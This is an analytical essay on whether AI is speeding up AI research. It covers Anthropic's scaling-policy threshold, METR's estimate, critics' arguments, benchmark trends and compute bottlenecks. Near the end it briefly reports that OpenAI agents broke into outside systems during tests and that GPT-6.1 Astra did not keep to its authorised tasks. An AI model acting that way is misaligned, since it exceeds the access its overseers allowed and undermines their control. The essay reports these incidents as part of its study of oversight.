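Google's best-known figure is also the share of code generated by AI. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. Coding agents were not yet widely used, and AI mostly suggested code as people typed, so the figure is not comparable with Anthropic's for 2026. The savings from AlphaEvolve, such as the 1% cut in Gemini's training time, are smaller but are better evidence of research progress.

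### Anthropic's threshold for doubled progress

Anthropic has made its most specific claims about research progress under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules on the safeguards it needs as its models become more capable. One threshold in the policy concerns AI that dramatically accelerates progress. As Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the version from July 2026 sets two conditions:

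1. Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve twice as fast as they did at the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI R&D.
2. The cause is plausibly AI automating AI R&D, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

By the time it gets there, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to monitor everything that happens inside its own AI development, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

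The first condition requires a measurement, for which Anthropic has its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. If its models used to gain 10 points a year, they would now have to gain 20 to meet the condition. One unusually good model would not be enough, since it could follow a slow period. The second condition requires a judgement about causes, which can't be made from scores alone.

#### From "not met" to "met"

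For most of 2026 Anthropic held that it had not reached such a point. In its February risk report it argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating R&D was very low. METR reviewed the argument in May and found that the report did not adequately support it. This was partly because people answer surveys about their own productivity inaccurately, and partly because AI could speed up R&D substantially well before automating all of it (METR, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, 2026).

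Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that in August Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, though it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast. Its estimates rose within weeks in its system cards, the documents on testing and risks that come with each new model. Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the September card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times in the card for Haiku 5.5, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* by the blogger thezvi.

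METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, and published its findings on 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The figure on Anthropic's index was 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR's figure was higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku card because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

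METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one, since 80% of the 0.9 increase is 0.72. Whether that satisfies the second condition depends on how strictly one reads "plausibly". Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in this study, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

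Anthropic reached the same verdict on different grounds. On 9 November, it wrote in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it told investors in a stock-market filing that the company had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because the card concerns a single model and the filing concerns the direction of the company's research. The policy's first condition also covers progress that Anthropic expects, so the policy allows the kind of finding made in the filing.

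The company's earlier finding of no sustained doubling therefore no longer reflects its position, though an expected doubling is weaker evidence than an observed one.

#### How far the public can check

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. METR admits that readers have to trust its judgement more than they ideally should, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the deletions make the work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that he defended them by saying that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

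METR says that progress during the baseline period, 2023 to 2025, may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, where agents do best, so it may overstate the improvement in harder research.

The study allows a useful comparison of personal and company-wide gains. In informal polls, staff with access to Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, roughly double what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Even if they were accurate, Amdahl's law implies that the company's overall speed would only double if about 55% of the work went 12 times faster and the rest did not speed up. The gap between a 12-fold personal gain and a twofold company-wide gain could therefore reflect exaggeration, bottlenecks or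 both.

Staff also told METR that AI contributes to research mainly by helping people rather than by working fully autonomously. So Anthropic could double its pace while people still directed the work, and that speedup would not by itself show how far its agents had progressed towards full autonomy.

### Naam's critique

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, published the most detailed sceptical reading of such figures in September 2026. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, accepts that AI is helping to improve itself and expects very rapid progress. But he estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* sums up his reasons:

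- OpenAI's data show that AI can automate only short pieces of the research process.
- Research has diminishing returns, so each gain in capability speeds it up by less.
- Faster progress would therefore need exponentially more money and computing power.
- There was no sign yet that progress had accelerated.

The point about short tasks accurately describes what agents could do alone, given how often OpenAI's researchers had to intervene. It is weaker evidence against a speed-up, because METR found that most of the gain at Anthropic came from AI assistance. The growth models show that diminishing returns alone do not determine whether progress slows.

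METR's report directly addresses the last point. When Naam wrote, two months before the report appeared, only the companies could see how their unreleased models scored. As thezvi notes, someone who looks only at public models can still argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace.

But a doubled pace does not refute Naam's main estimate. Suppose each gain in capability produces a further gain *f* times as large, while chips and staff keep growing at their old rate. A gain of 1 then leads to further gains of *f*, *f*², and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − *f*). Progress settles at 1/(1 − *f*) times its former pace, and becomes self-sustaining only when *f* reaches 1.

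Naam thought the loop was 5 to 10 times too weak, which implies an *f* between 0.1 and 0.2 and a pace 11% to 25% faster. METR estimates that AI makes the pace about 1.7 times as fast, which corresponds to an *f* of about 0.4. That would make the loop at least twice as strong as Naam thought, but less than half as strong as it would need to be. The rough calibration by Cunningham and colleagues gives an *f* of 0.6, but it uses a fourfold productivity figure that they considered too high.

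This conversion is rough because it assumes the pace has settled. *f* is lower if Anthropic is getting a one-time boost from handing new kinds of work to agents, and higher if recent models have not yet had their full effect. *f* can also change as models improve, so a value below 1 today does not rule out self-sustaining acceleration later.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has sped up but argue that each unit of it takes more resources than the last, and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replies to the sceptics that AI research resembles mathematics, where models went in a few years from failing at four-digit addition to solving a famous open problem. He thinks both fields reward persistence in looking for results that people have missed. The comparison works well for research with a clear score but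 less well for choosing which question to ask, since researchers can't check a research direction as they would a proof and usually have to try it.

Naam concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be next. He also calls for better data.

### Reasons to overstate and to understate

Anthropic published its June figures while preparing to go public at a valuation that Fortune (2026) put at almost $1 trillion. Its most successful product is a coding agent, so a report that Claude writes most of Anthropic's own code also advertises Claude. The essay ended by arguing that the world should have the option to pause AI development. According to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*, Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the industry, called this cost-free rhetoric ahead of the share sale.

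Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* raises a related suspicion, that any market leader would like its rivals to stop catching up, but judges Anthropic's leaders to be sincere because they had worried about uncontrolled AI for years. OpenAI's message was similarly mixed. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that on the weekend OpenAI announced its research intern, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown by AI companies and mandatory safety rules.

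A company also has reasons to report less progress than it has made. Anthropic's own policy commits it to expensive safeguards when it crosses a threshold, and the company warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Fast progress invites regulation, and disclosing details about what works would help competitors.

The November filing deserves more weight than a blog post because false statements to investors carry legal risk. But investors have stronger grounds to sue a company that concealed a danger than one that warned of a danger that never arrived. This gives companies a reason to declare early that they have met a threshold.

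The market's reaction does not show which motive is stronger. On 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it would delay the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks and wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to build the next one. Its shares rose about 7%. In *Same Song, New Ticker*, Tech Trenches doubts that anyone outside the company could verify the delay, and notes that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise may have had little to do with the announcement. Amodei repeated at the time that AI could not yet build its own successor, and added that it might soon be able to.

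METR's estimate was higher than the one Anthropic had just published, which is the best evidence that the companies were not simply exaggerating. The companies also disclosed unflattering results, such as the 20% in the next-step test and the interventions in OpenAI's longer tasks. However, METR relied on data from Anthropic, so its estimate is not fully independent.

### What companies could publish

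In their note on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, two of the paper's authors credit AI companies with releasing a lot of useful data in the preceding six months. But METR's note adds that there are many more facts the companies could release, and the paper includes a "wish list" for them. The calibration in the paper, and the gaps in the figures above, suggest which data would help most:

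| Data | What it would help to settle |
|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress inside the company, quarter by quarter | Whether better AI speeds up the discovery of better methods, the most uncertain link in the calibration |
| Growth in research staff, in chips for experiments and in the computing power that agents use | Whether progress has grown faster than its inputs |
| Test scores of unreleased models, with the dates when training ended | Whether the pace has changed since the last public model |
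| Results of successive models on the same research tasks with the same budget | Whether each model is a better researcher than the one before |
| Time spent on each step from an idea to its use in a large training run | Where the bottleneck is now |
| Trials in which some teams work without the newest model | How far staff estimates of their own productivity are wrong |
| The share of successful improvements that agents proposed | Whether research judgement is passing from people to AI |

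McCandlish's objection applies to some of these data more than others. A description of a new training method would help a competitor directly, whereas a growth rate or trial result reveals little about how the company achieved it. For more sensitive data, a company could give outside reviewers full access, as Anthropic did with METR, and agree in advance which summary figures they may publish.

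## Whether AI progress has accelerated, and what limits it

METR's estimate that Anthropic has doubled its pace is based largely on private data. Public test scores are less current, but they cover the whole industry and go back to early 2023. They can show whether progress has been linear, as Chollet expected, and whether its pace has changed.

### Two measures of capability

A single test tracks progress only for a while, because early models fail nearly every question and later ones answer nearly all of them correctly. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) therefore combines many tests of different difficulty into one scale. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* describes the ECI's method as an early attempt. The scale is fixed by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

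Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a similar index of mathematics tests:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + exp(−a · (θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty answers correctly half the time. If a is 0.1, a model 10 points better answers correctly 73% of the time, and one 20 points better 88%. Each additional 10 points multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor, about 2.7, much as a fixed rating gap does in chess.

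METR's time horizon uses a more familiar unit, the time a task takes a skilled person. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating a model's success rate to the logarithm of the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts that the model will succeed half the time. The horizon measures task difficulty, and the model may take more or less time than a person would. METR estimates that the horizon was about three and a half minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

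### The same years on two scales

The best score on the index has risen in a nearly straight line since September 2024, at 14 points a year by Epoch AI's estimate. Over much the same period, the time horizon has doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The table applies both rates to the same two years.

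| Date | ECI on the trend line | Gain over the year | Time horizon (September 2024 = 1) | Gain over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 137.3 | | 1 | |
| September 2025 | 151.4 | 14.1 | 8 | 7 |
| September 2026 | 165.6 | 14.1 | 64 | 56 |

Progress looks linear on the index and exponential on the time horizon, so Chollet's forecast of linear progress seems right on the first measure and badly wrong on the second, mostly because their scales differ. In the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. At that rate, a gain of 14 points a year corresponds to about three doublings, or roughly 8 to 9 times as much effective computing power (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the methods). If effective computing power grew linearly instead, each doubling would take longer than the last and the index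 would flatten.

A straight line on the index therefore doesn't confirm Chollet's forecast, and steady doublings of the time horizon don't show that AI is improving itself. A change in either trend would be more informative. If a self-improvement loop were adding more to progress each year, the index would gain more points per year and the time horizon would double faster.

Even this test assumes that equal steps on a scale are about equally hard, which is not quite true of the time horizon. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Beyond that range, difficulty rises steadily with length. Increasing a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though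 both are tenfold increases. Models passed through the easier range in 2023 and 2024, so if doubling times stayed the same afterwards, models would have been improving faster than before.

### The acceleration of 2024

In April 2026, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability to test whether the pace of progress had changed. The slowest was a single straight line, and the fastest was a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. It fitted each curve to the earlier data and checked how well the curve predicted later models, mainly those of the following six months. For the time horizon, it used the logarithm, so that steady doublings would also appear as a straight line.

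Progress had sped up on three of the measures: the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Two separate straight lines, one for ordinary language models and one for reasoning models, best predicted progress on these three. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and developers train them to do so largely with reinforcement learning. The first ones appeared in September 2024 and brought a one-off jump in performance, after which reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning models gained 14 points a year on the ECI and ordinary models 6.

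The estimated date and size of the change depend on how one fits the trend lines. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which tracks the best score across all types of model, estimates that the score rose 90% faster after April 2024. It also cites a 40% acceleration in the time horizon in October 2024. Several upward-bending curves also fitted individual measures well, so the data do not rule out a gradual acceleration.

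The fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and developers had not aimed their recent training at such conditions. There were also few older results for comparison. The three measures that showed acceleration mainly test programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, so other abilities may not have improved as quickly.

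The acceleration was real, but it came too early to be good evidence for a self-improvement loop. Claude Code appeared only in February 2025, and in METR's trial from that spring, AI slowed experienced developers down. People had found a new way to train models, and it worked very well. Such discoveries are compatible with Yudkowsky's view of progress and also with Chollet's, since he expected new advances to offset the growing difficulty of science.

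The forum post *METR Time Horizons* explains why this kind of acceleration might fade. It estimates that horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year since. Companies at first spent only a tiny part of their computing budgets on reinforcement learning, so they could increase that spending much faster than their total budgets. Once it makes up a sizeable part, it can grow only about as fast as the rest. The post predicts that progress will slow for this reason in 2026 or 2027.

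### A steady public trend since then

The index's growth had neither slowed nor sped up again by the summer of 2026. The best score rose by 13.4 points in the 11 months between o1-mini and GPT-5, and by 12.5 points in the next 10 months, up to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Both rates are about 15 points a year. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September, slightly above the 165 that Epoch AI's line gives for that date. The rate from GPT-5 to Astra was about 16 points a year, an increase too small to establish a new acceleration.

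The website Globaia, which charts Epoch AI's data, puts the current record at 174. This later figure looks more dramatic but is hard to interpret. Epoch AI's trend line reaches 169 in early December 2026, with a 90% prediction range of about 165 to 175, so 174 would be high but within the range. Globaia also gives GPT-4 a score of 122, compared with 126 in Epoch AI's September table, which suggests that the two sets of scores use slightly different scales.

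METR's time horizons should show a second acceleration more clearly, but they have become harder to measure. When METR (2026) updated its tasks in January, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The models had not changed, so changing the tasks was enough to make progress look considerably faster.

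Time horizons are hardest to measure on the longest tasks. METR warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, a range that the best models had already reached. It can add longer tasks, but few people will spend weeks on a test problem so that METR can time them. The November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose title begins *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also says in its title that these capabilities are harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, METR estimated how long people would need for the much longer tasks it had added. Any error in those estimates changes the measured horizon. If METR estimates 80 hours for tasks that would take people 40, the horizon is about twice as long as it should be, a difference equal to four months of progress at the usual pace.

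The update did find that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on its tasks that call for judgement than on coding. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that time horizons on real work inside companies are far shorter than METR's and grow more slowly. The time horizon is therefore good evidence that AI is getting better at checkable tasks, but it can't yet show whether doubling times shortened during 2026.

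#### How one company can speed up while the industry does not

Anthropic's apparent doubling can be consistent with a steady index. In Epoch AI's September table, the best score among Anthropic's public models rose from 126.5 in February 2024 to 146.9 in September 2025, or about 13 points a year. It then rose to 162.5 in June 2026, or about 22 points a year. Fable 5 still had the company's highest score at the end of August, and measuring to that date lowers the second rate to about 17 points a year.

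Part of Anthropic's 15.6-point gain came from catching up. It was 3 points behind GPT-5 in September 2025 and just ahead of OpenAI's best model by the following June, so about 4 points came from overtaking OpenAI. The rest matched the progress of the industry's leader. A company can close such a gap partly by adopting methods that others have shown to work. The scores are also uncertain by about 3 points in either direction, so a rate calculated over eight months is only approximate.

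METR had evidence beyond these public scores. The Indian Express lists three unreleased models whose training ended between July and October, after most of the public results in Epoch AI's table. METR also thought Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) warns that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. If the acceleration is real and other companies share it, the public index should start to rise faster as such models come out.

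### More computing power or better methods?

The index's steady rise required rapidly growing inputs. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies, which helps pay for computing power, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing eightfold a year. Chollet described the same pattern in science, where exponentially growing resources brought linear results. However, the comparison is weaker than it looks, because an index that gains a fixed number of points per doubling would show this pattern even if research had not become harder.

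To find out how much better methods contributed, we need to know how fast algorithms improve without more chips. Published estimates seem to agree at first. Epoch AI found that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level halved about every eight months, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. A team led by Hans Gundlach estimated a threefold yearly gain. The forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that these figures describe three different things:

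- Epoch AI's figure partly reflects growing models. The Transformer design has a bigger advantage over older designs in large models than in small ones. Suppose its advantage is ten times greater at 2025 sizes than at 2018 sizes. A company that adopted it in 2018 and then only built bigger models would seem to have made its algorithms ten times better, without a single new idea.
- Amodei's figure may count some gains twice. If a company buys more chips, the share of their capacity that it can use may fall from 60% to 40%. Engineers who restore it to 60% have made training 1.5 times as efficient, but the company has only got back to where it was before the purchase.
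- The threefold gain concerns the cost of running a model, not of training one. The post attributes it mainly to distillation, which means training a small model on the answers of a larger one.

According to the post, the core learning method has produced less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year, excluding the Transformer and a correction to the balance between model size and data. Its author had never trained a language model and called the analysis quick and tentative. But the argument about growing models draws on Gundlach's research, and it matters here because such gains would stop if models stopped growing.

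Training a model about as capable as GPT-2 cost about $73 in 2026, compared with about $43,000 in 2019, a 600-fold reduction. The post divides this into 6-fold cheaper hardware, 5-fold better learning methods, 2.5-fold better use of the chips and 8-fold better data. These factors are guesses that fit the total. Together, the gains other than cheaper hardware come to about 100-fold, or just under a doubling each year.

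The next table shows what the estimates of training efficiency would mean for the index at a rate of 4.5 points per doubling. The index has gained about 14 points a year.

| What the estimate covers | Gain in efficiency per year | Points it would add per year |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning method, apart from the Transformer | about 1.3-fold | 2 |
| Training to a given level (Epoch AI) | 2.8-fold | 7 |
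| Efficiency in general (Amodei's guess) | 4-fold | 9 |
| All stages of training (the newer Epoch AI estimate) | 10-fold | 15 |

Better methods could therefore explain almost none of the index's rise or all of it. The figures for computing power don't settle the question either. Globaia estimates that computing power grows fivefold a year, which would add about 10 points to the index. Adding the 7 points from Epoch AI's older estimate gives 17, which is more than the index gained, so the conversion to points is only rough. The estimates depend heavily on what researchers count as an algorithm. The narrowest one leaves out data and reinforcement learning, which have probably mattered more in recent years than network design.

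### Research on a fixed supply of chips

If progress depends mainly on more computing power, automating researchers' work will help less. Cunningham and colleagues name four inputs that could each slow recursive self-improvement: human labour, and computing power for experiments, for running AI agents and for training. Most of the debate is about computing power for experiments.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well research labour can replace computing power, based on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between the two from 2014 to 2024. Their measure is the elasticity of substitution, σ. When computing power becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers, a company uses about σ% more of it per researcher.

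If σ is above 1, a growing AI workforce could keep speeding up research on the same chips. If σ is below 1, the chips cap useful research effort, and software progress could explode only if each advance made the next one easier to find. In that case, human researchers could set off an explosion without any AI. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

They got two very different estimates of σ. When they measured computing power in raw calculations, σ was 2.58, which makes labour a good substitute for computing power. When they instead counted experiments at nearly the size of a leading model, σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

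An invented example shows how one company's records can support both results. Suppose wages stay level, the price of computing falls to a tenth, and the company buys 100 times as much computing per researcher. A tenfold fall in price has led to a hundredfold increase in use, so σ is 2. Suppose also that leading models now require 1,000 times as many calculations. A full-size experiment then costs 100 times as much, and the company runs only a tenth as many per researcher. Measured by experiments, a hundredfold rise in price has led to a tenfold cut, so σ is 0.5.

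The disagreement is about whether researchers need experiments that grow with the leading models. Whitfill and Wu could not decide this from their data. If the version with raw calculations were complete, accounting for model size should not change its result, but it did. However, they had no direct figures for research computing. They relied on a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to all four companies in every year. This assumes that the number of full-size experiments never changed, which makes the estimate near zero especially unreliable. The analysis has only 27 data points, one for each company and year.

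AI could also ease the compute bottleneck by learning more from small experiments. If an experiment at a thousandth of full size is good enough, the same chips can support a thousand times as many useful experiments. Whitfill and Wu include a term for this in their model and treat it as constant, but better research judgement could raise it.

Anthropic's experience is some evidence against the most pessimistic estimate. If σ were zero, a larger AI workforce could not have sped up research without more experiments, yet METR credited AI with most of the acceleration. However, METR ruled out only faster growth in *training* compute as the cause, so Anthropic may also have devoted more chips to experiments. Infobae reports that METR saw no serious limit in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress at Anthropic within 12 months, but METR was not confident and had changed its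 mind about possible obstacles several times. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding, according to thezvi.

#### Human work can also set the ceiling

Unlimited computing power would not remove every limit either. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives the most research a company could do if AI had no shortage of chips but could perform only a share α of the tasks:

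maximum research = L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

L is the amount of human labour, and σ, which must be below 1, now describes how well one research task can replace another. If tasks cannot replace each other at all, σ is 0 and the formula becomes Amdahl's law, so automating 90% of tasks allows at most a tenfold increase. With σ at 0.5, the limit is 100-fold. Better AI raises this limit only by automating more kinds of task. Making the existing agents cheaper or running more of them brings a company closer to the limit but doesn't raise it.

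#### Do the best ideas work only at large scale?

Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest post in Epoch AI's newsletter, gives another reason to expect a shortage of computing power. He and his colleagues at the University of Chicago distinguished algorithmic advances that help models of every size from those that help only large models and do little for small ones, or even make them worse. If the most valuable ideas are of the second kind, researchers with few chips may test them on small models and wrongly reject them.

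The team tested several advances on a reduced version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters. Three advances that help at any model size were together equivalent to a 3.5-fold increase in computing power. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs, gave no gain in training at this size, although several large models rely on it. The team estimated from published literature that the Transformer gives a 10-fold to 50-fold gain at large scale. Josephson suggests that scale-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the total historical gain.

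The experiments give this conclusion less support than it may seem. They showed that some methods bring modest gains in a small model, but the team did not train large models, so the evidence for large gains comes from other people's work. Nearly all the scale-dependent advances the team found were the Transformer and its derivatives, and one exceptional invention is weak evidence of where the next large gain will come from. The study also left out post-training, which has produced much of the recent progress and often relies on experiments with smaller models.

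Tom Davidson, whose estimates with Eth point towards acceleration, replied that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. By Josephson's account, Davidson also observed that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though only a few experiments can be as large as the leading models. Josephson called this a fair point but answered that "small" experiments have grown too. A trial on hundreds of modern chips is small only compared with a leading model. Davidson's observation shows that companies can make discoveries without full-size runs, but not what would happen if their experiments stopped growing, because that has not happened yet.

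### Counter-reactions

Chollet expected progress in one part of a system to provoke counter-reactions as well as bottlenecks. Limits on chips and electricity are the most obvious candidates. So far, spending has kept the supply growing. If each year computing power grows fivefold and chips deliver 30% more calculations per dollar, spending has to grow almost fourfold. The revenue growth Todd reports for 2025 was higher.

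Spending cannot keep growing this fast for long. Five more years at the same rate would multiply it by about 800 and enormously increase demand for electricity. If growth in computing power then fell from fivefold to twofold a year, the index would rise by about 8 points a year instead of 14, at the conversion rate used above, unless better methods made up the difference. A shortage of computing power would slow progress for as long as it lasted. This limit is the most likely to produce what Chollet predicted, but it has not yet shown up in the index.

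The United States has deliberately limited China's chip supply through export controls, which kept the Chinese company DeepSeek from buying the best chips. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in about 2.8 million chip-hours, whereas Meta used about 31 million hours on more powerful chips for a version of Llama 3.1. More efficient methods made up for much of DeepSeek's shortage, as Yudkowsky would have expected. But Josephson points out that its most effective methods work best at large scale, so it still needed many chips.

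In 2026 the companies also began to slow themselves down. After agents broke into outside systems during tests, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned run until the end of the month. It paused more training in September after another incident. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call for a voluntary slowdown, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump opposed it. At the end of November Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks.

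These count as counter-reactions because the models' growing abilities provoked them, but they are small so far. Even a six-week halt across the whole industry would have lowered the index by less than 2 points, and a single delay postpones later progress without reducing its rate. Withholding a release does even less to slow a self-improvement loop, because a company can keep using the model for its own research. To make progress linear, companies would have to pause for longer and longer as their models improved, and the agreement to slow down is voluntary.

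Anthropic's other commitment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to build the next, could have a more lasting effect because it applies to every round of the loop. The older model can keep working during the wait, so the company loses only the newer model's advantage over it. The wait would take up about 15% of a three-month round but almost half of a one-month round, so the rule would slow a fast loop much more than a slow one.
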